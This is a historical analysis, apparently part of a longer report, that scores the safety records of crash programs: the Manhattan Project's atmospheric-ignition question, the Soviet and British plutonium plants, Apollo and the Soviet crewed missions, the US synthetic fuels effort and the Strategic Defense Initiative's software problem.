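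The safety factor of 1.6 is small, but it applies to air at 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about one million degrees. The hot region would also have to be large, or the energy would escape before the reaction could spread. The 1946 report considered a sphere of air 57 meters in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas Trinity's core weighed about six kilograms.

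Bethe gave the public a second, independent argument. The centers of ordinary stars are at about 20 million degrees and contain the same elements as air and water, yet their fuel lasts for millions or billions of years. Stars can sustain even this slow burning only because their great bulk traps the heat. He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins" but wanted a fresh check before anyone tested a much more powerful one.

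The physical case against a bomb igniting the atmosphere is stronger than the written record of how scientists assessed that risk before Trinity. Teller and Konopinski apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, but the surviving full account is dated 13 months after the test. It concludes that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". According to Wiescher and Langanke, before the test nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Oak Ridge built an accelerator to do so only in the early 1950s. The measured rates were lower than Teller's team had assumed. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, which gave him a reason to make its risks look small by comparison.

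The people who made the calculation decided, along with their superiors in the project, that it was good enough. There is no known record that they asked civilian leaders, and secrecy ruled out an outside review. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but doubts that they managed it well, since they wanted the bomb to work and nobody independent was there to disagree. He suggests that a second team could have analyzed the problem separately and that a "red team" could have made the best case for stopping, neither of which would have required telling the public.

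In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth were more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure came out slightly lower. When a radiation physicist repeated this story in 1975, Bethe replied in a letter that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the letter.

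Bethe was probably right that no such calculation existed. The known analysis compares energy rates and does not yield a probability, and Buck was reporting a conversation about events 17 years earlier. But the risk was in one sense a matter of probabilities, because the physicists could have made a mistake. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance of a serious error and, given such an error, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bomb would ignite the air. The total risk would have been 1 in 100,000, or ten in a million, which is above the limit Buck reported. These numbers are invented, but they show why the safety of relying on a calculation that rules out a disaster depends on how well it was checked.

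The error Ord has in mind came in the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it reacted, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted. That is a reasonable warning about missed reactions, but it does not make atmospheric ignition in 1945 a near miss. At the temperatures Trinity could reach, a threefold error would not have changed the result. The scientists were right by a wide margin, though their process would have had trouble catching a mistake.

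### The Soviet and British plants

The Soviet program ignored its own radiation limit of about 0.1 rem per shift, or 30 rem a year, which was close to the American limit. At the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, the average reactor worker received roughly 90 rem in 1949. Average doses at the plant that separated the plutonium passed 100 rem soon afterward. Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in between 1,500 and 2,100 Mayak workers, depending on the count. Later studies found more cancers of the lung, liver and bone among workers who had taken in plutonium.

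In one case, haste led directly to large radiation exposures. In January 1949 the first reactor's fuel channels were corroding and leaking, and the Soviet Union had enough uranium for only one load. Managers had workers pull out about 39,000 radioactive slugs, sort them and put the usable ones back, instead of discarding the damaged fuel and waiting for more. The work took weeks and gave many workers very large doses. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, joined in the sorting. The reactor restarted in March, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August.

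Mayak also poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. It discharged about 2.75 million curies between 1949 and 1956, nearly all of it in 1950 and 1951. Around 28,000 people lived along the banks, and the government moved about 7,500 of them, mostly years too late. Doctors initially diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in 940 villagers, but a later review confirmed only 66 cases. A long-term study of the villagers attributes to radiation about 2.5 percent of their deaths from solid cancers up to 1999 and about 60 percent of their leukemia deaths, which together make fewer than 100 deaths.

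The Kyshtym explosion, named after a nearby town, occurred on September 29, 1957, when the cooling failed in a Mayak waste tank and the dried salts inside heated up and exploded. The blast threw out about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close by, but a plume carrying a tenth of it crossed an area where some 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people, the nearest within about ten days and others over the next two years. Most estimates of the eventual deaths run from a few dozen to about 200. Studies of the exposed villages do not support a circulating claim of more than 8,000 deaths.

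The Kyshtym explosion is weaker evidence about crash programs than the worker doses are, because Mayak built the tank that exploded several years after the first bomb, and by 1957 managers had had time to install better cooling and instruments. The Techa discharges began in the months before the first test, when the plant had no other working plan for much of its waste.

Britain had fewer people to protect and less money. It needed plutonium for a test in 1952, so its engineers built two reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, and cooled them by blowing air through the core and up a chimney. Air cooling was quicker and cheaper than Hanford's water cooling and did not need such a remote site, but anything that burned in the core would go straight into the open air. John Cockcroft, a senior physicist, insisted on filters after construction of the chimneys had begun, and colleagues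 called them his folly.

The British program had no known radiation deaths among its plant workers by the time it tested its first bomb off the Australian coast in October 1952. Five years later, one of its reactors at Windscale caught fire. Neutrons displace carbon atoms in a reactor's graphite, which stores energy that can escape suddenly as heat. The designers had not planned for this, so operators periodically warmed the core to release the energy in a controlled way. During one of these releases in October 1957, they heated the core a second time, relying on instruments that were not at the hottest points, and fuel ignited. It burned for about three days before they put it out with water.

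Production pressure contributed to the Windscale fire. Harold Macmillan's government wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could prevent one, and hoped that success would restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. Windscale therefore had to make tritium and other bomb materials it was not designed to produce, in new cartridges that burned more easily. Managers had also lengthened the interval between releases of the energy stored in the reactor's graphite, because each release interrupted production. They were short of staff, and the operators had no proper manual for the procedure.

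Nobody died in the fire itself. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, though little of the iodine, and officials banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. In 1983 the government's radiation protection board estimated that the release, including its polonium, would cause 33 cancer deaths. It later raised the figure to about 100, because newer research had found a higher cancer risk per unit of dose. A 2007 reassessment suggested about 240 cancers, not all fatal. A study of workers who fought the fire or cleaned up after it found no clear effect on their death rates.

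### Safety scores

The short score covers harm that was evident by the first test. The long score also covers harm that appeared later, including accidents at plants the crash program built.

| Program | Short horizon | Long horizon | Main reason for the long score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | Met | Partly met | Good protection for most workers, poor protection for people near Trinity |
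| Soviet atomic bomb | Missed | Missed | Worker doses about three times the program's own limit, and the Techa discharges |
| British atomic bomb | Met | Partly met | The Windscale fire, with filters and a milk ban that limited the harm |

The Soviet score is the most certain, because leaving out Kyshtym would not change it. The British score is the least certain, because someone who counts the 1957 fire as a failure of Cold War production could fairly change the long score to "met", although the program chose the air-cooled design in its rush to build the first bomb. A strict scorer could lower the United States' short score to "partly met", since fallout reached the ranches on the day of the test and the project's doctors measured it.

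## Crew safety in Apollo and the Soviet crewed space program

Apollo's managers went further than the bomb programs, which set limits on radiation doses, by setting a limit on the chance of killing a crew. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) lists the goals from the program's specification for a lunar landing mission as a 0.999 probability of bringing the crew home alive and a 0.90 probability of mission success. Popular accounts often give the goal for mission success as 0.99.

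### How NASA divided the goals

If a mission needs every part to work, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Engineers call this Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on Germany's V-1 flying bomb and later joined Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama. According to *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015), Lusser calculated that von Braun's plans for reaching the Moon would fail, and returned to Germany.

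NASA gave each main part of the vehicle its own target for mission success. By mid-1965 the contracts with manufacturers implied somewhat different values.

| Part | Target in the specification | Value implied by contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V first stage | 0.95 | 0.907 |
| Saturn V second stage | 0.95 | 0.916 |
| Saturn V third stage | 0.95 | 0.941 |
| Instrument unit, which steered the rocket | 0.99 | 0.992 |
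| Command and service module | 0.96 | 0.964 |
| Lunar module | 0.98 | 0.987 |
| All parts multiplied together | 0.80 | 0.74 |

NASA gave the last figure as 0.73. The original targets multiply to only 0.80, so the mission would have fallen short of 0.90 even if every manufacturer had hit its target. Much of the further drop came from the engines. The first stage's builders had assumed that each of its five engines would be 0.999 reliable, but the contract values imply about 0.99.

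Crew safety needed a different calculation because a crew can survive a failed mission. NASA's analysts divided the flight into 27 phases and worked out how the astronauts could get home from each. They then estimated how often a failure would leave the crew able to turn back, and how often the return would work. They put the chance of survival at 0.96, or a 1 in 25 chance of losing the crew, when the goal was 1 in 1,000. Because the calculation used targets instead of test results, it showed that the plan was inconsistent but did not measure how dangerous the spacecraft was.

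Other estimates were much more pessimistic. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes a NASA analysis that put the chance of success below 5 percent. The agency's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. The estimate was far too low. Apollo landed six times in seven attempts, and the odds against that would have been about ten million to one if each attempt had had a 5 percent chance.

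NASA also had a better reason to rely less on probabilities. According to *Apollo Experience Report* (Levine and McCarty 1972), proving the hardware's reliability statistically would have taken at least 15 to 20 times as many test articles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a whole mission met the 0.999 goal would have taken about 3,000 flights without a loss. Engineers instead tested two production units of a typical component, one beyond the conditions they expected in flight and the other for the equivalent of two missions. The spacecraft had to pass more than 1,200 of these tests before flight.

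Designers also followed a rule that no single failure should kill the crew or force them to turn back. In *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control*, Levine gives this rule as an example of relying less on numbers alone. Such a rule is much easier to check than a probability, because an engineer can go through a list of valves and work out what happens when each one sticks. But it can protect a crew only from failures that someone has listed.

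### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the Apollo 1 capsule, on top of an unfueled rocket. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside. In ordinary air, oxygen contributes only about 3 pounds per square inch, so the cabin held more than five times the usual amount. At 6:31 p.m., one of the astronauts reported a fire.

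The inner hatch opened inward, and the pressure of the hot gas held it shut until the cabin burst. By then the crew were about to lose consciousness, and toxic gases killed them. Workers on the launch tower took five and a half minutes to remove the hatches. An explosive hatch would have opened at once, but NASA had abandoned that design after one blew too early on Grissom's Mercury flight and he lost the capsule (American Spacecraft, *Tragedy and Recovery*).

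The review board thought an electrical arc had probably started the fire but never proved it. Its main conclusions, in NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, were about the conditions of the test. The cabin was full of material that could burn, the test was "extremely hazardous", and nobody responsible for it had recognized the danger. No fire or medical team was standing by, and neither the crew nor the workers outside had a procedure for a fire in the cabin.

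Critics blamed the Apollo 1 fire on the race to reach the Moon by 1970, and the program's records suggest haste. Test staff received 209 pages of changes to the procedure the evening before the test and four more that morning, though the accident review board concluded that these late changes did not contribute to the fire. The manufacturer had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and engineers issued 623 more after delivery. The board also found faulty wiring and leaks of flammable coolant.

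Haste explains the poor workmanship better than it explains the use of pure oxygen. NASA had used pure oxygen throughout the earlier Mercury and Gemini programs without a fatal fire. According to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, a Senate committee concluded that this success had led to "overconfidence and complacency", despite many documents on the danger of fire in pure oxygen. Managers with the same beliefs might well have run the same test in a slower program.

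Apollo's rapid growth weakened its safety staff. Rice (1975), in *Apollo Experience Report*, describes a small advisory office in Houston that had worked well when everyone knew each other. As Apollo hired large numbers of people and began building hardware, the office grew too slowly and lost touch with the engineers. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA put most of the Houston center's safety groups into one office under the center's director and gave it experienced engineers. Before each mission, the office listed the remaining hazards and had to justify accepting them.

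Engineers also replaced much of the flammable material and protected the wiring and plumbing. They designed a one-piece hatch that opened outward in under ten seconds. On the launch pad, the cabin now held 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen, though crews still breathed nearly pure oxygen at low pressure in space. NASA flew no astronauts until October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire, and still landed on the Moon five months before Kennedy's deadline.

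### Apollo 13

The Apollo 13 accident began with damage to one of the spacecraft's oxygen tanks on the ground. The tank's heater had two safety switches meant to cut the power if the tank got too hot. The switches could handle 28 volts, but the launch site's equipment supplied 65. Shortly before the flight, the tank would not drain normally, so technicians ran the heater for hours to empty it. The higher voltage welded the switches shut, the heater stayed on, and the heat ruined the insulation on the wires of a fan inside the tank.

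On April 13, 1970, two days into the Apollo 13 flight, the crew turned on a fan inside one of the two main oxygen tanks. Its wires short-circuited and their insulation caught fire in the oxygen. The tank burst and damaged the other main tank, which leaked until it was empty. The command module needed that oxygen for electricity and water as well as for breathing. The two tanks were supposed to back each other up, but because they sat side by side, one failure disabled both.

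The three astronauts moved into the lunar module, which had its own oxygen, batteries and engine. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, the module kept them alive for most of four days, though it was expected to last only two. Some of this margin was deliberate, as the 1965 plans listed the module's descent engine as a backup for getting home if the main engine failed on the way to the Moon.

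The Apollo 13 crew was lucky that the oxygen tank burst when it did. In the 1965 flight plan, a docked and fully stocked lunar module was available for about 65 of the mission's 199 hours. If the tank had burst after the landing, or on the way home, the crew would almost certainly have died. Apollo 8 flew around the Moon without a lunar module. NASA later removed the fans, put a third oxygen tank in a different part of the spacecraft and added a reserve battery. Rice thought the program had dealt properly with its hazards except for the fire "and perhaps" Apollo 13, but Apollo 13 seems to count as an exception too.

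### What eleven flights can show

Apollo flew 11 crews between 1968 and 1972 and lost none of them in flight. If each crew had the same chance *p* of surviving, the chance of all 11 surviving was *p*¹¹.

| Chance of losing a crew on each flight | Chance of 11 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Apollo's goal) | 98.9% |
| 1 in 25 (calculated from the 1965 targets) | 63.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 56.9% |
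| 1 in 10 | 31.4% |

The clean record therefore cannot show that Apollo met its goal. Even if the true risk had been fifty times the goal, at 1 in 20, NASA would have had a better than even chance of losing nobody. NASA's inspector general has put the risk to Apollo crews at 1 in 10, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). A clean record is only about three times as likely at the goal's level of risk as at 1 in 10.

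Apollo 13 also suggests that the risk was well above the goal of 1 in 1,000. Suppose one flight in 11 has a failure that serious, the failure is equally likely at any hour, and the crew survives only if a full lunar module is attached. The chance of losing the crew on a given flight would then be roughly 1 in 16. This estimate is very rough because it is based on one accident, but only a large error would bring it down to the goal.

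The Space Shuttle flew often enough to test official estimates of its risk. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two crews, about one every 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right and 39 percent if the engineers had been right.

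Jones probably overstates how much NASA's decision to end risk analysis during Apollo contributed to the Shuttle's dangerous design, which gave the crew no means of escape. NASA did commission a risk study for the Shuttle, which found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 in 40 launches. The agency then "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Managers who could overrule that study might have built the same Shuttle even if NASA had continued risk analysis.

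NASA has since become more candid about risk. For the first landings of Artemis, its current Moon program, it accepts up to a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew, more than thirty times the risk Apollo's goal allowed.

### The Soviet crewed program

Sergei Korolev, the Soviet chief designer, set a cautious rule that the final Vostok spacecraft should make two successful uncrewed flights before anyone flew in it. It made both in March 1961, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth the next month. But in March a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, had died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber on the ground. Soviet officials hid his death until the 1980s, so NASA could not learn from it before the Apollo 1 fire, although American records already contained enough warnings of the danger.

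In 1967, a year after Korolev died, his successors sent up a cosmonaut in the new Soyuz spacecraft even though all three attempts to fly one uncrewed had gone badly. Controllers could not steer the first properly, the second's rocket exploded on the launch pad, and the third came back with a hole burned in its heat shield. The Soviet Union had gone two years without a crewed flight, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions, and Soviet leaders wanted two Soyuz spacecraft to dock in orbit in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary.

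Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on April 23, 1967. One of the two solar panels failed to open, leaving the ship short of power, so controllers brought him back early and canceled the launch of a second ship that was to carry three cosmonauts. Soyuz 1's main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground. Investigators concluded that the second ship probably had the same parachute fault, so canceling its launch may have saved the crew. The next crewed Soyuz flew 18 months later.

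Soyuz 11 carried Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev to Salyut 1, the first space station, in June 1971. On the way home, the jolt of separating the spacecraft's modules opened a valve, and the cabin lost its air in about two minutes, killing all three men. Pressure suits would have saved them, but the capsule was too small for three men in suits. Soviet designers had first left out suits in 1964, to fly three men in a Voskhod spacecraft before the Americans could fly two. After Soyuz 11, the program flew only two cosmonauts at a time, in suits, until a redesigned capsule made room for three in 1980.

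The N1, the rocket for a Soviet Moon landing, launched four times between 1969 and 1972, each time without a crew, and failed every time. To save time and money, the program never built a stand for firing the complete first stage, which had 30 engines. If each engine is 99 percent reliable, Lusser's law gives a 74 percent chance that all 30 work, compared with 95 percent for the five engines on the Saturn V's first stage. This comparison overstates the N1's disadvantage because it could lose a few engines and keep flying. The Soviet government canceled the rocket in 1974 and denied for years that it had been racing to the Moon.

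The flight records alone are weak evidence that Apollo was safer. The Soviet Union flew 23 crews by the end of 1974 and lost two. If all 34 Soviet and Apollo flights had been equally risky, there would have been a 45 percent chance that both losses were Soviet. How each program responded to test results is better evidence. NASA stopped crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire until it had rebuilt the spacecraft, whereas Soviet managers launched Komarov after three failed tests.

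### Safety scores

Harm to crews shows up at once, so the short and long horizons give the same scores.

| Program | Crewed flights | Crews lost in flight | Crew deaths in ground tests | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 11 | 0 | 3 | Partly met |
| Soviet crewed space program, to 1974 | 23 | 2 (four men) | 1 | Missed |

NASA's aim of protecting its astronauts covered tests on the ground, and three Apollo astronauts died in one that the review board found needlessly dangerous. A lenient scorer could still rate Apollo "met", because Kennedy promised a safe return from the Moon and every crew that went there came back. The Soviet program would score "missed" even without Soyuz 11, because managers had clear warning before the fatal Soyuz 1 flight. The N1 rocket does not affect the Soviet score, because it never reached orbit and nobody tested whether it could carry a crew safely.

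## Synthetic fuels and missile defense: safety goals in programs that missed their main objective

The U.S. synthetic fuels program and the Strategic Defense Initiative raise the same scoring problem as the Soviet N1 rocket, on a much larger scale. Both ended before most of the planned technology existed, so few people could have been harmed by it, and counting either program as safe would give it credit for failing to build that technology.

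### The rise and fall of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation

President Jimmy Carter signed the Energy Security Act on June 30, 1980, after the Iranian revolution had cut oil supplies and driven up prices. The act set production targets for synthetic fuels, which are liquids and gases made from coal, oil shale or tar sands. The targets rose to 2 million barrels a day by 1992. The chemistry was old, and Germany had flown much of its air force on fuel made from coal during the Second World War, but the United States had no large commercial plants when the act set its targets.

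The Synthetic Fuels Corporation was supposed to reach those targets by taking on much of private companies' financial risk. Under a price guarantee, the government paid the difference if the market price fell below an agreed level. Under a loan guarantee, it repaid the lender if the company could not. While officials set up the corporation, the Energy Department ran an interim program with more than $5.5 billion. GAO's *Unresolved Issues Resulting From Changes in DOE's Synthetic Fuels Commercialization Programs* (1981) lists the department's three large awards that summer: a price guarantee of up to $400 million for Union Oil's shale plant in Colorado, a $1.1 billion loan guarantee for another shale project, and a conditional guarantee of $2.02 billion for the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which would turn coal into gas.

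The plan made sense only if oil stayed expensive. Imported crude cost American refiners an average of about $37 a barrel in 1981 and $14 in 1986. Exxon abandoned the second shale project in May 1982, putting more than 2,000 people out of work. By 1983, according to the *Report of The Committee On Synthetic Fuels* (1984), falling prices and plentiful supplies had weakened interest in the national program.

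The Great Plains coal gasification plant worked technically but failed financially. GAO's *Status Of The Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* (1984) reported that in November 1983 the plant was 95 percent complete, about two weeks behind schedule and under its expected cost to date. Its owners were already considering pulling out because new price forecasts implied large losses. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation approved up to $720 million in price guarantees to keep them in, but the Energy Department rejected the deal because energy prices were too low to make the plant economical. The owners then defaulted on a $1.54 billion loan, although the plant had met its production targets, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985). A North Dakota power cooperative bought the plant in 1988 and kept it running for decades.

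In addition to low prices, the Congressional Research Service blames environmental issues, a lack of support from the Reagan administration and administrative problems for the corporation's end. For much of 1984, its board had too few members to make awards. The corporation had funded only four projects when it closed in April 1986.

### Known dangers in synthetic fuel plants

Well before 1980, doctors had evidence that coal liquids were dangerous. In 1952 Union Carbide started a plant at Institute, West Virginia, that made chemicals by treating coal with hydrogen under high pressure. The company's doctor later reported about ten cases of skin cancer among 359 workers, many times the expected number. Palmer's longer-term follow-up of 50 workers who had handled the plant's heavy oils, reported in *Quick response evaluation of energy related occupational safety and health programs* (1977),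 found no evidence that the exposure had raised their risk of dying from cancer. But a group of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the company had been inspecting its workers' skin every three months since 1955, which a hurried new industry might not have done.

Government laboratories were still working out which substances were harmful. Energy Department researchers had traced much of the cancer risk in animals to the primary aromatic amines, a group of compounds in the heavier coal liquids, so engineers could look at ways to remove them, such as treating the product with hydrogen. Another waste product, acridine, made cricket embryos grow duplicate head structures. This finding is little evidence of the risk to people, but it shows how early the research was when Congress set its production targets.

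Investigators also found polynuclear aromatics, a family of compounds that includes several known carcinogens, on most of the surfaces they wiped in existing coal gas plants. Workers could therefore absorb the compounds through their skin without breathing any fumes. The investigators, whose study was sponsored by NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, noted that these plants had no standard program of medical checks.

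Nobody knew how dangerous a full-size synthetic fuels industry would be. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, kept its evaluation "relatively informal and qualitative" because it did not know which processes companies would choose, what those processes would emit or how well controls would work. Plant designers had concentrated on efficiency and had not yet applied fault tree analysis, a standard method for tracing how small failures combine into an accident.

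### A duty to measure emissions

The Energy Security Act contained a safety provision, Section 131(e), which required every company that received aid to write a plan for monitoring emissions that might affect health or the environment. The company had to consult the Energy Department, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's board had to accept the plan.

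This duty to measure harm did not limit how much harm the plants could do, though ordinary laws on air, water and workplace safety still applied to them. Congress also exempted most of the corporation's actions from the usual federal requirement to study environmental effects before making a major decision.

The arrangement also left each company to design the checks on itself. In the Energy Department's own demonstration projects, the government measured emissions and workers' exposure and paid for research on their health effects. For the corporation's projects, the government relied on plans that the sponsors had written, as GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Management of Demonstration Projects Would Be Limited* explained in July 1981.

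A month later, GAO found that the agencies could not agree on how the monitoring rule should work. Energy Department and EPA officials were waiting for the companies or the corporation to contact them. The corporation's officials thought the agencies should approach the companies first and did not want to give environmental guidance themselves. One EPA official thought it would be inefficient to work with every applicant before knowing how the corporation meant to approve the plans. GAO recommended that the corporation publish guidance on who should contact whom and when.

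In 1982, Representative Toby Moffett worried that the Synthetic Fuels Corporation might commit money to a Wyoming project before the state had issued its permits. GAO found that the corporation had not yet awarded any money, and its slowness limited this kind of harm.

Cuts and production targets did more damage to the safety research. The Reagan administration wanted to end the department's pilot and demonstration plants, where much of the health research took place, and leave further development to industry. It proposed spending $31.6 million on synthetic fuel health research in fiscal 1982, compared with the $51.8 million the Carter administration had planned. The corporation was a poor substitute for the department because it could not fund plants without commercial-size parts. A demonstration plant making 20,000 barrels a day would also contribute less to the corporation's production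 targets than a commercial plant making more than 50,000. The targets therefore encouraged it to skip the stage at which engineers could have learned about the hazards at lower cost. The auditors said newer processes might have been cleaner because researchers would have had more time to study their effects.

The plants that opened had mixed records. Cool Water, in California's Mojave Desert, turned coal into gas and burned the gas to make electricity. The Cool Water Coal Gasification Program agreed to monitor air, water, solid waste, worker health and local social effects from 1984 to 1989. The plant's air emissions were well below the federal limits for new coal-fired power plants. Its worker health report, *Cool water coal gasification program*, covers only June 1984 to December 1987, which is too short a period to detect the many cancers that take more than ten years to appear. At Great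 Plains, the sulfur-removal equipment worked poorly, and for years the plant released more sulfur dioxide than its state permit allowed. Its later owner installed a large scrubber in the 1990s.

These plants were too small a share of the planned industry to show whether it would have been safe. The two largest, Great Plains and Union Oil's shale plant, had a combined planned output of 1.6 percent of the 1992 target, and smaller projects bring the total to roughly 2 percent. If the full industry would have killed 50 workers a year, one at 2 percent of the size would be expected to kill one a year. It would have a 37 percent chance of no deaths in any given year, so it could easily look safe for a while even if the work was dangerous.

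### Reagan's missile shield

In his speech of March 23, 1983, Reagan asked the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to find a way to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". A long-range Soviet missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States. The best time to destroy it was in the first few minutes, while its engines were burning brightly and it had not yet released its warheads and decoys. Only weapons in space, or beams that could reach across space, could hit a missile that early, so the program put much of its early effort into lasers and particle beams.

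The American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, asked a panel with access to secret research to assess those beam weapons. Its 1987 report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, found that chemical lasers needed at least 100 times more power than they had achieved to be useful in a defense. Excimer lasers, which produce short pulses of ultraviolet light, needed at least 10,000 times more energy per pulse. The panel thought it would take ten or more years of intensive research just to learn whether beam weapons could work and survive an attack.

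The program's managers called the report too pessimistic. Their stronger reply was that their first deployment no longer depended on beams. By 1987 they planned to use interceptors that would destroy missiles by crashing into them. They later adopted a design called Brilliant Pebbles, in which thousands of small interceptors would each find their own targets. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) dates the end of Brilliant Pebbles to early in the Clinton administration. By then the missile defense program had spent about $30 billion, and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

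The program's goal also shrank. The 1987 plan was meant to stop only part of a Soviet attack, in the hope that uncertainty about the result would deter the Soviets from attacking. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the program toward defending against much smaller strikes of up to about 200 warheads.

### Parnas's case against the battle software

Whatever weapons the program chose, computers would have to run the battle, because people could not track thousands of objects and assign weapons to them within minutes. In 1985 the program hired David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had worked on Navy aircraft, for a panel on the computing problem. He resigned that June and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Parnas, who did not object to military work, argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust this particular software.

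He started from a difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge that holds 10 tons and 20 tons will almost certainly hold 15, so engineers can test a few loads and trust the ones in between. But a program can work for inputs of 10 and 20 and fail for 15 because of one wrong character. Large programs have so many possible states that testers can try only a tiny share. In practice, programmers make large systems dependable by putting them into use, watching them fail and repairing them.

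Parnas thought a missile defense would rule out that process at every stage. The programmers would have to describe targets and decoys that the Soviet Union designed to fool them. They could not rehearse with thousands of real missiles and nuclear explosions. During an attack, the enemy would destroy parts of the computer network, and the fighting would end before anyone could fix an error. Mathematical proof would not solve the problem, because a proof can show only that a program matches its specification, and the specification would be partly guesswork.

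An experiment for the program in the same month illustrates the point. The Space Shuttle was supposed to turn a mirror toward a laser on a mountain in Hawaii, about 10,000 feet above sea level. Controllers entered the height in feet, but the Shuttle's computer read it as nautical miles and pointed the mirror into space. Two days later they tried again with the right number, and the test worked. The mistake was trivial, but they could fix it only because they had a second try.

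The Eastport Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave the most careful reply. It agreed that a tightly coordinated, centrally controlled system would be unworkable, and criticized the program for choosing weapons first and leaving the software until later. It proposed battle stations that would act almost independently, so that engineers could learn about the whole system by testing a few stations and an error in one would not spread to the rest.

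How much this helps depends on whether the stations fail for separate reasons. Suppose there are 100 stations and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than half fail is practically zero. If the stations all run the same program and the 10 percent is the chance that it contains a fatal error, there is a 10 percent chance that they all fail at once. Parnas added that the stations could not really be independent, because they would need each other's tracking data to tell warheads from decoys.

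Writing several versions of the software does not fully solve this. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 separate versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In a million tests, at least two versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more often than if the failures had been independent. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

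Other defenders compared the software to the long-distance telephone network, which was also huge and kept working well when equipment broke. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's best-known operating system, told Congress he saw no reason why engineers could not build the software with existing methods. Some supporters also argued that the defense did not have to be perfect. If it might stop most of an attack, a Soviet planner could not count on the attack succeeding. This argument is a good defense of the 1987 plan, but accepting it means giving up the goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete.

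In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment mostly sided with Parnas. It noted that the telephone network had become dependable through years of daily use, which a missile defense system would not get. It judged the probability to be significant that the system "would suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real war.

Later missile defenses support the argument about learning from use, but also show its limits. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its software used a slightly inaccurate value for one tenth of a second when it calculated time. After about 100 hours of continuous running, the accumulated error was a third of a second, and the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. The designers had expected crews to run the system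 for much shorter periods. Corrected software reached the battery the next day. Israel's Iron Dome has shot down thousands of short-range rockets since 2011, which shows that complex battle software can work, but its engineers have been able to improve it between attacks. Nothing since has refuted Parnas's stronger claim that nobody could know in advance whether such software would work in a first and only use. Tests of AI systems can share this difficulty.

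### Protection and safety

Parnas's argument is about whether the Strategic Defense Initiative could achieve its purpose of protecting Americans from Soviet missiles, not whether it was safe. A safety goal concerns harm from the program itself or its product. For example, a lifeboat that is too small for all the passengers fails at its purpose, but it would fail on safety in this sense if it crushed a sailor while the crew lowered it.

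The program missed its safety goal if safety means protection, because after ten years the country had no more defense against a Soviet attack than when Reagan spoke. If safety also includes avoiding harm from the defense itself, the main hazards never arose because the program deployed nothing. A deployed system might have mistaken a space launch for an attack and fired at it. Planners considered powering equipment in orbit with nuclear reactors, and a Soviet satellite with a reactor had scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Critics also feared that a partial shield would tempt one side to strike first in a crisis.

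Using the narrower meaning of safety is fairer to the other programs in the count. Nobody judges the Manhattan Project's safety by whether it shortened the war, or Apollo's by whether it impressed the Soviet Union. If a program's purpose involves saving lives, its technical failure should not also count as a safety failure.

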